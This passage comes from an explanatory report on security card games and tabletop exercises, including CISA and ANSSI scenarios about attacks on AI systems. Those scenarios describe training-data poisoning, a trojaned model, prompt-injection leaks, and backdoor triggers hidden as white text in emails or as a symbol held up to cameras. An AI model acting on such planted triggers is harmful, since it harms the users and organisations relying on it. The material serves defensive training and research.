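The comments add up to 32, so some students made more than one point. The number who complained about the explanation of the rules equaled the number who called the game instructive. The question was open, so the counts show only what students chose to mention, and some of the 20 who didn't complain about the rules may still not have understood them. Another 13 students gave no answer.

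The large groups probably made the game worse. If each card took two minutes, a group would get through 30 cards in an hour. Each student would have fewer than four turns in a group of eight, but seven or eight in a group of four. Some of the complaints may therefore have more to do with this workshop than with the game.

Sørensen concludes that the engagement he observed "shows promise" for the deck as a training tool, and he warns that results from students may not apply to practitioners. The test supports no stronger conclusion, because he reports no count of the risks the students found, no test of what they learned, and no comparison with students who used something else. A group that spent the hour reading the BIML-78 beside a diagram might have found more risks or fewer. To find out, a researcher could give some groups the deck and others the list, have them all analyse the same system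 for the same time, and mark the results against one answer key, as Scandariato and colleagues did with STRIDE.

### What the studies of older games found

Researchers have studied Protection Poker, the game that inspired Shostack, in more detail. It has numbers on its cards instead of threats, and teams use it to estimate how risky each planned feature is. The players vote by putting down cards, explain their differences, and vote again until they agree. Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*, give the formula for a modified version:

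risk = (sum of the values of the assets involved) × exposure

An asset is anything of value that needs protection, and exposure is how easy the feature makes an attack. Asset values and exposure are both scored on a scale up to 100, relative to the project. Suppose the furniture company wants to let customers change their delivery address by email. If it values its orders at 60 and its customers' addresses at 40, and puts the exposure at 80, the risk is (60 + 40) × 80 = 8,000. A feature that shows managers the sales figures, valued at 50, with an exposure of 20, has a risk of only 50 × 20 = 1,000.

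Students in the study noticed that these numbers can be misleading. If the company lists home and business addresses as two assets worth 40 each, the first feature's score rises to 11,200, though the feature has not changed.

Tøndel and colleagues tried the game with three groups. The first was 34 students in Norway, in six teams that spent about three months building software for outside customers. The second was people from industry, who mostly played in single sessions at their companies or at a conference. The third was 58 students on a security course in North Carolina, who used the game to assess new features for a medical records system. Questionnaire answers varied a lot.

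| | Norwegian students, end of course | Industry participants | Security students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires returned | 30 | 21 | 46 |
| Would like to use the game in future | 15 | 12 | 38 |
| Would not | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Agree that it improves the product's security | 5 | 16 | 37 |

The Norwegian students had spent the longest trying to apply the game to their own projects, and they were the least convinced that it made the product more secure. The industry participants were mostly saying what they expected after one session. But four of the six Norwegian teams had projects with little to protect. All five students who saw an improvement came from the other two teams, which returned ten questionnaires. The low number of students who saw an improvement may therefore reflect the projects more than the game.

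There are also reasons to discount the high figure from the security students. They already knew more about security, and about 10% of them said they had not fully taken part in the game they were rating. Laurie Williams, who invented the game, also co-wrote the paper.

The researchers saw useful discussions in both the student teams and the companies. In interviews, the Norwegian students said they had learned about security and, more often, that they had learned how their teammates understood the project. Yet only one of the six teams played again without the researchers, and only once. Important points got lost because nobody wrote them down, and teams couldn't tell from the finished ranking what to do next.

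Tøndel and colleagues also studied Elevation of Privilege in several student software projects. *Understanding challenges to adoption of the Microsoft Elevation of Privilege game* (2018) reports that the game helped students discuss and learn about security but seemed to have little impact on development. The time the game took, how it played out, and hints that didn't fit the project made students less willing to accept it.

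The Protection Poker study used questionnaires, interviews and observation, and nobody counted the security flaws in the finished software, so it can't show whether the game makes software safer. There is better evidence that discussions often don't lead to changes in the product, a problem teams can do something about. Tøndel and colleagues recommend that one person take notes during the game, including ideas for tests and defences, and that someone be responsible for turning the results into development tasks.

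### Newcomers, rules and time

The strongest argument for card games is that they involve people who would otherwise say nothing. At one company, Tøndel and colleagues watched team members contribute to the discussion after saying they didn't know much about security. Such people can be valuable to an analysis, as the support staff in New York were. Vinkovits found that when he didn't deal himself any cards, developers took more responsibility for the analysis and stopped waiting for the security specialist to tell them what to do.

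He also reported that LogMeIn had used Elevation of Privilege for all its threat modelling for two years, and that nearly every session revealed at least two or three serious problems nobody had raised before. This is the best sign that the game can find real risks at work. But it comes from a manager who promoted the game, and LogMeIn did not compare the game with ordinary meetings of the same length. Since the developers had not analysed those designs together before, any structured discussion might have found problems.

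Taking turns doesn't guarantee that everyone joins in. In three of the six Norwegian teams that played Protection Poker, dominant or passive players made the mood worse, and students complained that some people had too much influence. Rules can also put off the newcomers a game is meant to attract. *What Do Privacy Advertisements Communicate to Consumers?* (2024) cites critics who found Control-Alt-Hack, a classroom card game about security, too hard to play and not much fun, although teachers said it raised awareness. Players of another card game, Privacy, also found it too difficult. Agile Stationery's *Playing Elevation of Privilege at Leeds Digital Festival* reports that keeping score was stressful for the people running the game.

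Some of these problems are easy to reduce. Later editions of Elevation of Privilege contain less jargon, so the warehouse manager might have understood her card. A facilitator who knows the game can explain the rules as questions come up. A team that finds the scoring confusing can drop it, as long as players still have to connect each card to the diagram.

Time is a harder problem. At two minutes a card, the full deck of Elevation of Privilege takes almost two and a half hours. Companies told Tøndel and colleagues that their planning meetings were already full, and the researchers concluded that few teams would play Protection Poker in every round of development. A class at the University of Edinburgh deals each player only five cards from Elevation of Privilege. At the same pace, four players would finish in about 40 minutes, but they would see only 20 of the 74 threats, chosen at random.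 Someone who knows the system could instead pick the 20 most relevant cards beforehand, but they might leave out a threat they had overlooked.

The time is easier to justify for a team new to security, because the game also trains its members. Tøndel and colleagues suggest that a team with plenty of security knowledge may not need everyone to play, since one or two people can assess a feature faster. It would make sense for the furniture company to play once when it first designs the agent and again when the agent gets a new tool or a memory, with the security engineer present both times.

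## How does a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident run?

A scenario exercise begins with an attack already under way, unlike a card game. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two such exercises on AI in 2024, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, held another in February 2025. Both agencies have published scenarios that other organisations can reuse.

### The parts of a scenario exercise

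Organisers first choose objectives, because these determine whom they invite and what scenario they write. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives, three of which concern sharing information between companies and governments. A single company would usually need a narrower objective. The furniture company, for example, might want to know whether anyone can switch off its order agent at a weekend.

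An exercise has facilitators, players who discuss the incident, and usually observers who take notes. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes how the agency spread its players across several rooms so that each had a mix of backgrounds. Each room had two facilitators, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. The pairing makes sense because someone who knows only crises can't tell whether a proposed repair to a model would work, and an AI specialist may let the group spend too long on the repair and neglect the customers.

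The facilitators work from a script that the players don't see. In ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, each inject has a time in the story, a real time for releasing it, the news, and usually one or more questions for the group. Prompts follow in case the discussion stalls. The first inject about the attack has one main question and 19 prompts for a ten-minute slot, so facilitators have to choose which prompts to use.

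A short script for the furniture company could look like this.

| Time in the story | Inject | Question for the players |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | A customer emails to say that her desk has gone to an address she doesn't know | Who reads this before Monday? |
| Saturday, 11 a.m. | Two more customers report the same thing | Who may switch the agent off, and can they do it from home? |
| Saturday, 3 p.m. | The log shows that an outsider's email came just before each change of address | Whom does the company tell, and who handles orders while the agent is off? |

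If the players answer the second question by naming the developer, the facilitator can reply that he is on a plane and can't be reached. Good facilitators often add obstacles like this, because players tend to assume that every colleague will be available and every tool will work.

Afterwards, the players discuss what went well and what confused them, in a session that practitioners call a hot wash. The organisers then write a report that lists the problems and names a person responsible for fixing each one. Without a report, good ideas can be lost, as they were in many of the students' games of Protection Poker, where nobody wrote them down. CISA (2024) offers organisers at companies in the defence industry a template manual.

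### The scenario of June 2024

CISA's first AI exercise lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA described it as the federal government's first exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. CISA named 13 participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. Several of the companies sell protection for AI systems, so their praise in the announcement is weak evidence of how useful the exercise was.

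The scenario involves a spam filter similar to the one described earlier. The table lists the events in order and the decisions a company would have to make at each one.

| What the participants learn | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|
| 1. There is a warning about phishing, emails that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files | Should it change anything before an attack arrives, and whose job is that? |
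| 2. A retrained spam filter is letting attacks through | Is this a bad model or sabotage, and should the filter stay in use while staff find out? |
| 3. Investigators find a poisoned public dataset | Which earlier version of the filter is safe, and who else needs a warning? |
| 4. Staff have meanwhile downloaded a malicious copy of a model | Which computers should it isolate, and is this the same attacker? |

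Security staff will probably read the warning about phishing, but the people who retrain the filter may not, and they are the ones who could postpone the next update or check it more carefully.

The second decision is harder because a retrained filter can get worse for innocent reasons, such as test mail that doesn't resemble the company's own. Suppose 50 phishing emails arrive each day. The old filter let one through, and the new one lets through ten. Staff will receive nine extra phishing emails a day if the company waits for proof of sabotage, and all 50 if it switches the filter off. Restoring the old filter is better than either, and the company can do it without knowing the cause.

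But the company has to go back to a version trained before the public dataset was added. If it retrains every Monday and added the dataset three Mondays ago, the last three versions are all suspect, and it needs the one before them. It can do this only if it has kept its old models and a record of the data behind each one. This inject gives players a reason to ask whether their company keeps such records.

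In the BIML-78, the filter's failure is a case of `data:1:poisoning`. It also illustrates `raw:2:trustworthiness`, since the company relied on public data that an outsider could change. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes had the opposite effect, making the filter block legitimate mail. Staff notice missing mail sooner or later, but phishing that reaches an inbox looks like any other message, so a filter that lets it through can stay in use longer.

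The malicious copy of a model corresponds to `model:2:Trojan`, though the label fits less well if the file also installs ordinary malware when someone opens it. If the model only has hidden behaviour, replacing it with the genuine one may be enough, but malware could already have spread to other computers. The players therefore need to ask what the file did when it was opened, as well as what the model had learned.

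Both failures are supply-chain attacks. Design reviewers could have found both routes beforehand by drawing an arrow from the public dataset to the training process and another from the download site to the staff's computers.

### Why some officials arrived late

New government players joined the exercise only in its third module, probably because that is when they would become involved in a real incident. A spam filter that performs badly looks at first like one company's problem, and few companies would call a federal agency about it. But anyone else who trained on a poisoned public dataset may have the same weakness, and an agency may have heard from other victims.

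Bringing some officials in late also makes the exercise a better rehearsal of reporting, because they haven't seen the incident unfold. The companies have to decide what to tell them, and the officials have to ask for whatever is missing.

### The second exercise and the playbook

CISA held the second exercise in September 2024, with a scenario about financial services. The first had included mainly companies that make or protect AI, and the second added critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their work. About 150 people took part in the two exercises in total. Participants in the second also tried out a draft of the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025.

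The playbook covers sharing information about attacks on AI systems. CISA asks companies to report suspicious activity early, even if they have not confirmed an attack. After an incident, it asks what happened, how the company noticed, which AI systems the attack affected, what technical traces the attackers left, and what the company has done about it. In the June scenario, the company could usefully report the dataset and its version, some of the poisoned examples, and where staff found the malicious model.

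All of this is voluntary, as CISA stressed when it released the playbook, so the playbook doesn't require a company to disclose anything. It also covers only cybersecurity, not the wider safety of AI. It offers little help if the furniture company's agent changes the wrong order by mistake, with no attacker involved, although such mistakes ranked first in the company's table of risks. The playbook also doesn't explain how to repair a system, so a company still needs its own plan for withdrawing a model, choosing an earlier version and retraining.

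### Is information sharing one problem?

Joseph Lucas, who took part, praises CISA in *Thoughts* for running the exercise well and says there should be more. But he argues that the organisers framed the main question too broadly, because "information sharing" covers many different problems, depending on what someone wants to share and with whom. The Department of Justice and the Department of Defense have different missions and legal powers. A cloud provider, a company that sells access to AI models and a maker of security products have different customers and secrets. A group that includes them all may put a company in the same discussion as its supplier, customer and competitor.

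The June scenario shows why this matters. The company with the spam filter would have at least four kinds of information to offer.

| Information | Who could use it | Why the company might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the poisoned dataset | Everyone who trains on it | It has little reason to, once it is sure |
| The phishing emails that got through | Other companies' security staff | They may contain names and private details |
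| A list of the customers whose data the attackers reached | Those customers, and perhaps the police | Customers may leave or sue |
| A description of how the filter works and what fooled it | The people who repair it | Competitors and other attackers could use it too |

A single rule for all four would be too strict for the dataset or too loose for the customer list. Lucas suggests more specific rules about who receives what and about removing sensitive details first. He also suspects that companies already have enough channels, and hold back information because the risks of sharing it seem to outweigh the benefits. If he is right, a playbook that explains where to send a report solves the smaller part of the problem.

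In the organisers' defence, they have to start somewhere, as Lucas concedes. Narrower rules would also have been hard to design before anyone had watched these companies discuss an incident together. But the next exercise could apply his point by asking players to name the exact facts they would send, and to whom, and to explain anything they would withhold.

### The law behind the playbook

The legal risk of sharing threat data depends largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (confusingly also called CISA), which gives legal protections to companies that share such data with each other or with the federal government. The playbook relies on these protections, but they have become unreliable since it was published.

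Congress has let the cyber information-sharing law lapse twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) puts the number higher, at a handful of times in two years. Congress has kept renewing the law through short extensions, one of which moved its expiry to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until March 19 and extend the law again.

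The main obstacle to a longer renewal is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that a long-term version include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes their attempt to get the extension into a defence bill. The Trump administration has also called for a renewal of several years.

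A lapse gives companies' lawyers a reason to advise waiting, even though it doesn't prohibit any sharing. This is the kind of perceived risk that Lucas had in mind. An attack can spread from one company to the next in hours, so even a short delay could mean that a warning reaches the others too late.

No later edition of the playbook has appeared, and CISA has moved its announcement to an archive of pages that may not reflect current policy. Agencies routinely archive old press releases, so the move alone doesn't mean that CISA has abandoned the playbook.

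Other changes in Washington give more reason for doubt. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

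A company that planned its reporting around the playbook should therefore check whom to contact now. It could also rehearse the legal problem with an inject in which the 2015 law expired the night before, and ask its lawyers whether the security team may still send its report.

### The French exercise

Lucas also questions whether AI incidents need separate treatment. He sees AI as a technique that people will use in more and more fields, and he expects that they can adapt each field's existing procedures to it. The French exercise is a good way to examine this view because ANSSI published its findings as well as its script.

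ANSSI held the exercise on February 11, 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. More than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, from public bodies and about 70 companies. ANSSI organized it because it believed AI and cybersecurity specialists did not work together enough. The scenario covers six days, and the facilitators released its main events over two hours.

| Day in the story | Real time | Inject |
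|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:40 p.m. | A researcher finds that Alfred, an open-source office assistant, can leak data through prompt injection |
| 1 | 2:50 p.m. | NovaTrade Capital, a trading company, realises that its own assistant has this weakness |
| 2 | 3:00 p.m. | French, German and US agencies warn of phishing aimed at Alfred's users |
| 2 | 3:10 p.m. | Someone boasts online of having attacked NovaTrade and other companies, and its investigators confirm that an attacker used the weakness |
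| 3 | 3:25 p.m. | Blackmailers email NovaTrade's staff and demand payment |
| 3 | 3:35 p.m. | Alfred's maker, NeuralForge, starts to review all its products |
| 4 | 3:50 p.m. | Confidential documents appear online, and a journalist contacts NovaTrade |
| 5 | 4:00 p.m. | An airport that buys from NeuralForge denies using Alfred and says it has only custom-made video surveillance |
| 6 | 4:15 p.m. | The airport's surveillance staff report an abnormal number of false alarms |
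| 6 | 4:25 p.m. | The surveillance system detects armed people who aren't there and orders an evacuation |
| 6 | 4:40 p.m. | NeuralForge finds that attackers had poisoned the training data of both products |

The attackers had taught each model to react to a trigger. Alfred's trigger was a sequence of text, which they hid in phishing emails by writing it in white. The cameras' trigger was a symbol, which they hired people to hold up inside the airport. NeuralForge suffered `data:1:poisoning`, but for its customers the same attack was `model:2:Trojan`, because they had received models with hidden behaviour. The controls differ too, because NeuralForge could have protected its training data, while the airport could only test the finished model or limit what it was allowed to do.

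The airport's denial on day five was true but falsely reassuring, because the two products shared a supplier and the attackers had got into that supplier's training data. Players who accepted the denial learned forty minutes later that they should have asked NeuralForge which of its other models might have the same problem.

The evacuation points to a flaw in the airport's design. The surveillance system could order an evacuation on its own, so a false detection sent a crowd out of the building. An analyst using STPA would have asked when that command could cause harm, and might have required a guard to confirm the detection before an evacuation.

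### Adapting the French script

Anyone who reuses the script should change a few things. The times on day six are out of order, with the false alarms at 4:30 p.m. and the evacuation that follows them at 12:30 a.m. the same day. Many of the questions also invite general opinions. After the first inject, for example, the players discuss how suppliers and customers could share information better, which they can do without deciding anything. When the false alarms begin, a facilitator could instead ask who would remove the system's ability to order an evacuation, and after how many false alarms.

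The injects also arrive on schedule whatever the players decide. A group might switch Alfred off at three o'clock, but NovaTrade's confidential documents will still appear online at ten to four. A fixed script makes it practical to run the same exercise in several rooms at once, and it suited ANSSI's main aim of getting people to exchange ideas. A company that wants to examine its own decisions would do better to let some injects depend on them. If the players disconnect the assistant early, for instance, the next inject could report fewer stolen documents and a backlog of unanswered email.

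### Do AI incidents need their own plan?

The French participants largely agreed with Lucas. In its findings, ANSSI describes an AI system as first of all an information system, subject to the usual security rules, and says that organisations' existing crisis arrangements fully apply to AI. Much of NovaTrade's week would be familiar to any security team. The company's staff have to investigate a leak, preserve evidence, deal with blackmail and answer a journalist, whether or not the stolen files came through an AI assistant.

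But the participants also identified several things that an ordinary plan would probably lack:

- **Repair.** Retraining a model can be expensive, so a company may have to replace it temporarily or adjust some of its parameters.
- **Detection.** Staff should watch for changes in a model's behaviour, such as a rising rate of false alarms.
- **Manual work.** For critical tasks, people need a procedure that they can follow without the AI.
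- **People.** The specialists who run the AI systems need a place in the crisis team, and public warnings about weaknesses should make sense to them.

These additions fit into an existing plan, so a company doesn't need a separate one for AI, but they require specific preparation. If a company discovers during an attack that it has no earlier version of its model, following its usual procedure quickly won't solve the problem.

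The French findings on detection agree with Lucas's experience. He argues that security discussions focus too much on prevention, while noticing a break-in sooner and recovering faster bring larger gains. In both scenarios, the first sign of a poisoned model is a change in its error rate, as more phishing gets through the filter or the cameras raise more false alarms. A company that doesn't track these rates would have to wait for a user to complain.

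Participants in the French exercise suggested recording a model's written reasoning so that investigators could later find out why it had behaved strangely. These records may help, but a model's account of its reasoning can omit what influenced its output. After a poisoning attack, investigators would also need the original inputs and the training data.

ANSSI notes that the recommendations summarise the discussions and commit neither the participants nor the organisers. The published figures cover attendance and press coverage but do not measure how well the groups responded. The findings are best used as a checklist by experienced people, and they do not show whether exercises improve the response to a real incident.

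### Exercises in 2026

AI plays a different role in two more recent exercises. In July 2026, members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In November, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia added AI agents and an OpenAI product, Daybreak, to Crossed Swords, its training exercise for offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

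In these exercises AI was a tool for attacking other systems, whereas in the scenarios of June 2024 and February 2025 AI systems were the target. Organisations need to prepare for both, but the skills overlap only partly. Someone who has practised defending a power grid against faster attackers has not necessarily considered what to do when the grid operator's own model has learned from poisoned data. To prepare for attacks on its AI systems, an organisation could start with ANSSI's free kit, which is in English and includes the script, a player guide and a facilitator briefing, and replace NovaTrade and the airport with its own systems.

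## What do exercises show about real preparedness?

Like ANSSI, most organisers don't know whether their exercise has improved anyone's response to a real incident. Such an incident may not happen for years, so in the meantime they have to judge the exercise in other ways.

Researchers who evaluate training often use Donald Kirkpatrick's model, which separates four kinds of effect. The table applies it to the furniture company's exercise about a weekend attack on its order agent.

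| Level | Question | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did the participants like it? | The staff call it useful |
| Learning | Did they learn something? | They can say who may switch the agent off, which they couldn't before |
| Behaviour | Did they change how they work? | Someone with that authority is now on call every weekend |
| Results | Did they handle a real incident better? | When an outsider redirects orders, the staff stop the agent sooner than they would have without the exercise |

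Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The staff may enjoy the exercise and learn who can switch the agent off, but the company may still leave that person off the weekend rota. The last level also requires comparing the response with how it would have gone without the exercise, so a good response alone can't show that the exercise helped.

### What studies of security exercises have measured

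Published research on security exercises mostly stays at the first two levels. For *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) searched a database of peer-reviewed work in computing and engineering and found 140 candidate papers, 14 of which met their criteria.

Of the 14 papers Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, only three dealt with assessing the people involved. One proposed that observers score a team on its timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. Another collected observers' and facilitators' impressions afterwards, and the third studied facilitators' mistakes. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through participants' comments, surveys and group discussions, but none reported a specific research method. As the review describes them, none of these evaluations followed the participants into a real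 incident. The review may have missed some work because it searched one database with few search terms. Companies also have little reason to publish what went wrong in their own exercises.

The same group, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, later ran 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly students. That total may count some people more than once. Four kinds of exercise were part of a single university course, and each had 109 to 113 trainees over two years. If these were largely the same students, the number of different people is closer to 400.

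Vykopal and colleagues evaluated these exercises mainly through questionnaires that students filled in afterwards and discussions among the eight instructors. They report that students became more engaged and worked together more. These findings reflect students' reactions and instructors' impressions of learning. They report no comparison group and no test of students' knowledge before and after the exercises.

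Their observations are more useful for explaining how an exercise can fail to change anything. Trainees consistently wanted more time to go over their decisions than the schedule allowed. Vykopal and colleagues warn that people may leave with an experience but without a checklist or a next step, in which case the effect would end at the second level. They also warn of an "illusion of coverage", in which a facilitator follows the software from start to finish but misses what is happening in the room, such as whether a quiet team is thinking or stuck.

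Testing what people learned doesn't help if the test is too easy. Anwar and Liu (2025), in *AgentBnB*, turned the card game Backdoors and Breaches into a computer exercise with AI teammates and tried it on four graduate students. The students said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards. But they scored so high on a simple knowledge quiz that they had little room to improve, and four players were too few for even a harder quiz to show much.

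### Predicting success inside an exercise

Masaryk's software records every email and action during an exercise, which allows more exact study. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analysed 23 teams with 76 members in five sessions of about 90 minutes. The teams, mostly students, played incident responders who had to investigate suspicious network addresses, advise people affected by an attack, and write up their findings. The designers defined up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a particular address, and the software recorded which ones each team reached.

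Borchers and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether a team would reach a given milestone, using its emails and its actions since the previous one. The model achieved an AUC of 0.80 on teams whose data they had kept out of the training.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks cases. Here, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen milestone that a team reached than to a randomly chosen one that a team missed. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would produce 1. For example, if a model gives two reached milestones scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two missed ones 0.7 and 0.2, its only error is putting 0.7 above 0.6. It ranks three of the four pairs of reached and missed milestones correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the predictions were right, let alone that 80%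 of the teams were ready for an attack.

The emails alone and the record of actions alone each gave an AUC of 0.73, lower than the combined model, so each contained some information that the other lacked. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined model's AUC runs from 0.75 to 0.86. The model also may not have truly predicted whether a team would complete a task, because it used the team's activity since the previous milestone, which may have included the work that completed the task.

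Borchers and colleagues also graded the level of thinking in the emails, from a simple acknowledgement to drafting a new document, and compared it with the level the milestone required. Each step of mismatch lowered the odds of reaching the milestone by about 35%, but the levels and mismatches together explained only 4% of the variation in success. The researchers counted the 68 of 340 cases with no email as the largest mismatch, although most were simple jobs, such as blocking an address, that didn't require an email.

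These figures don't show how teams would perform in real incidents, because the model predicts milestones that the designers wrote. A team can do well by guessing what the designers want, or do badly because it solves the problem in a way they didn't foresee. Borchers and colleagues leave even a comparison with an outside test of learning to later work. Connecting milestones with real preparedness would require comparing how high-scoring and low-scoring teams cope with real attacks.

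### What emergency planners have measured

Health services have studied their own exercises more than security teams have, but with much the same emphasis. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies of exercises about disasters with many casualties. Ten studies measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning. Eight scored how people performed during the exercise, which Prashanth and colleagues place between learning and behaviour. Only two looked at later behaviour and three at results. (One study could count at several levels.)

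Even the three studies at the highest level show less than the label suggests. One followed hospitals' preparedness for two years after an exercise. Another reported that an organisation had set up a training platform and held more courses. Only the third concerned the response to a real emergency, the 2017 bombing of Manchester Arena. Only one of the 13 studies tested whether people still knew what they had learned, and that test came a week later.

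Participants' opinions are much easier to collect than evidence of how they perform in a real emergency. After a pandemic exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were "better prepared for a future health emergency", according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may have been right, but no emergency had tested this. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* gives slightly stronger evidence, because countries that had exercised together reported that this improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. This is still the countries' own judgement, and participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the main reasons to hold them.

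Many of the studies are also weak. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies that offered lessons on running better exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and the lessons often came from the people who had designed it. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality checks. The reviewers call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

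*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that emergencies are too rare for the usual statistical methods. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an exercise raises a company's chance of handling a serious AI incident well from 50% to 70%, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 90 incidents at companies that had held an exercise and another 90 at companies that hadn't. If one company in ten has such an incident each year, they would have to follow about 1,800 companies for a year and persuade every affected company to report what happened. They would also have to choose at random which companies held the exercise, since companies that volunteer may already be better prepared.

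### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

In Exercise Elsa, on March 22, 2017, 108 health workers in Manchester, mostly commanders, talked through an incident with about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff practised responding in real time to an imagined suicide bombing and gun attack at the city's airport. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment. The health service used the new plan that night.

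*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who had responded to the 2017 attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise beforehand felt better prepared by their training than the other 50 did. If exercises made no difference, a gap that large would appear about once in 1,000 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the researchers made 18 comparisons. None of the other 17 showed a clear difference. The two groups rated their own performance that night almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94 on average, and agreed about how well their organisations had coordinated the response.

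This may understate what the exercises achieved. Staff who had missed them worked beside colleagues who had attended, and everyone could follow a plan that the exercises had tested. In interviews, participants also gave specific examples of what they did differently. One had learned from an exercise to keep space in the operating theatre for patients with head injuries, and believed that this saved lives. Another said that staff had fixed a blood transfusion problem exposed by an exercise, and that the solution "paid massive dividends on the night". These changes in behaviour plausibly benefited patients.

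Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. The evidence is what people said about themselves months afterwards, and they chose whether to take part. The researchers did not, for example, compare how long patients waited for treatment at hospitals that had and hadn't joined the exercises.

The results are less encouraging for tabletop exercises than for operational ones. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the operational exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise, said the same (38%), and three of those five had attended both. The numbers are small and the exercises drew different people, so the exact percentages mean little. Prashanth and colleagues include the Manchester study in their review of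 tabletop exercises, but the scenario they list for it, a suicide bombing with a gun attack, matches Socrates. The best evidence that tabletop exercises improve a real response may therefore come mostly from an operational exercise.

Both exercises also took place only two months before the attack. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the card listing what to do and "fell into training mode", but couldn't say whether the training would have worked as well after six months. A six-month gap is realistic, because English hospitals have to hold a tabletop exercise once a year, so an emergency at a random time would come on average six months after the last one.

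### Finding a problem and fixing it

Manchester's police and fire service had also rehearsed. In May 2016, Exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The police officer directing the early response couldn't keep up with the work, and firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. During the Arena bombing a year later, the officer in the same role also had too much to do, and firefighters took more than two hours to arrive. Sir John Saunders, who led the public inquiry, called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan for such an attack, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports evidence that the emergency services had not dealt with the problems the exercise revealed.

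The hospitals fixed at least some problems in the two months after their exercises, while the emergency services left two serious ones in place for a year after Winchester Accord. Both reappeared in the Arena attack, which suggests that the exercise had identified the right weaknesses, but it didn't help anyone there because those weaknesses hadn't been fixed.

In 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Peters, in *Lloyd*, quotes the final report's conclusion that the country's preparations were "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. He also reports evidence that the lessons never reached local government because the central government kept them secret. Officials later prioritised Brexit preparations over carrying out the recommendations, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*.

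The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) has a section headed "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from experience. NHS Providers' summary of the inquiry's findings (2024) lists a failure to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks. It also says that planners paid too little attention to systems for testing, contact tracing and isolation.

Acting on every recommendation from Cygnus would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that critics have blamed the government for drawing on a flu plan in its early response to COVID-19. Cygnus was also about flu, and an exercise that shares a plan's main assumption is unlikely to show that the assumption is wrong.

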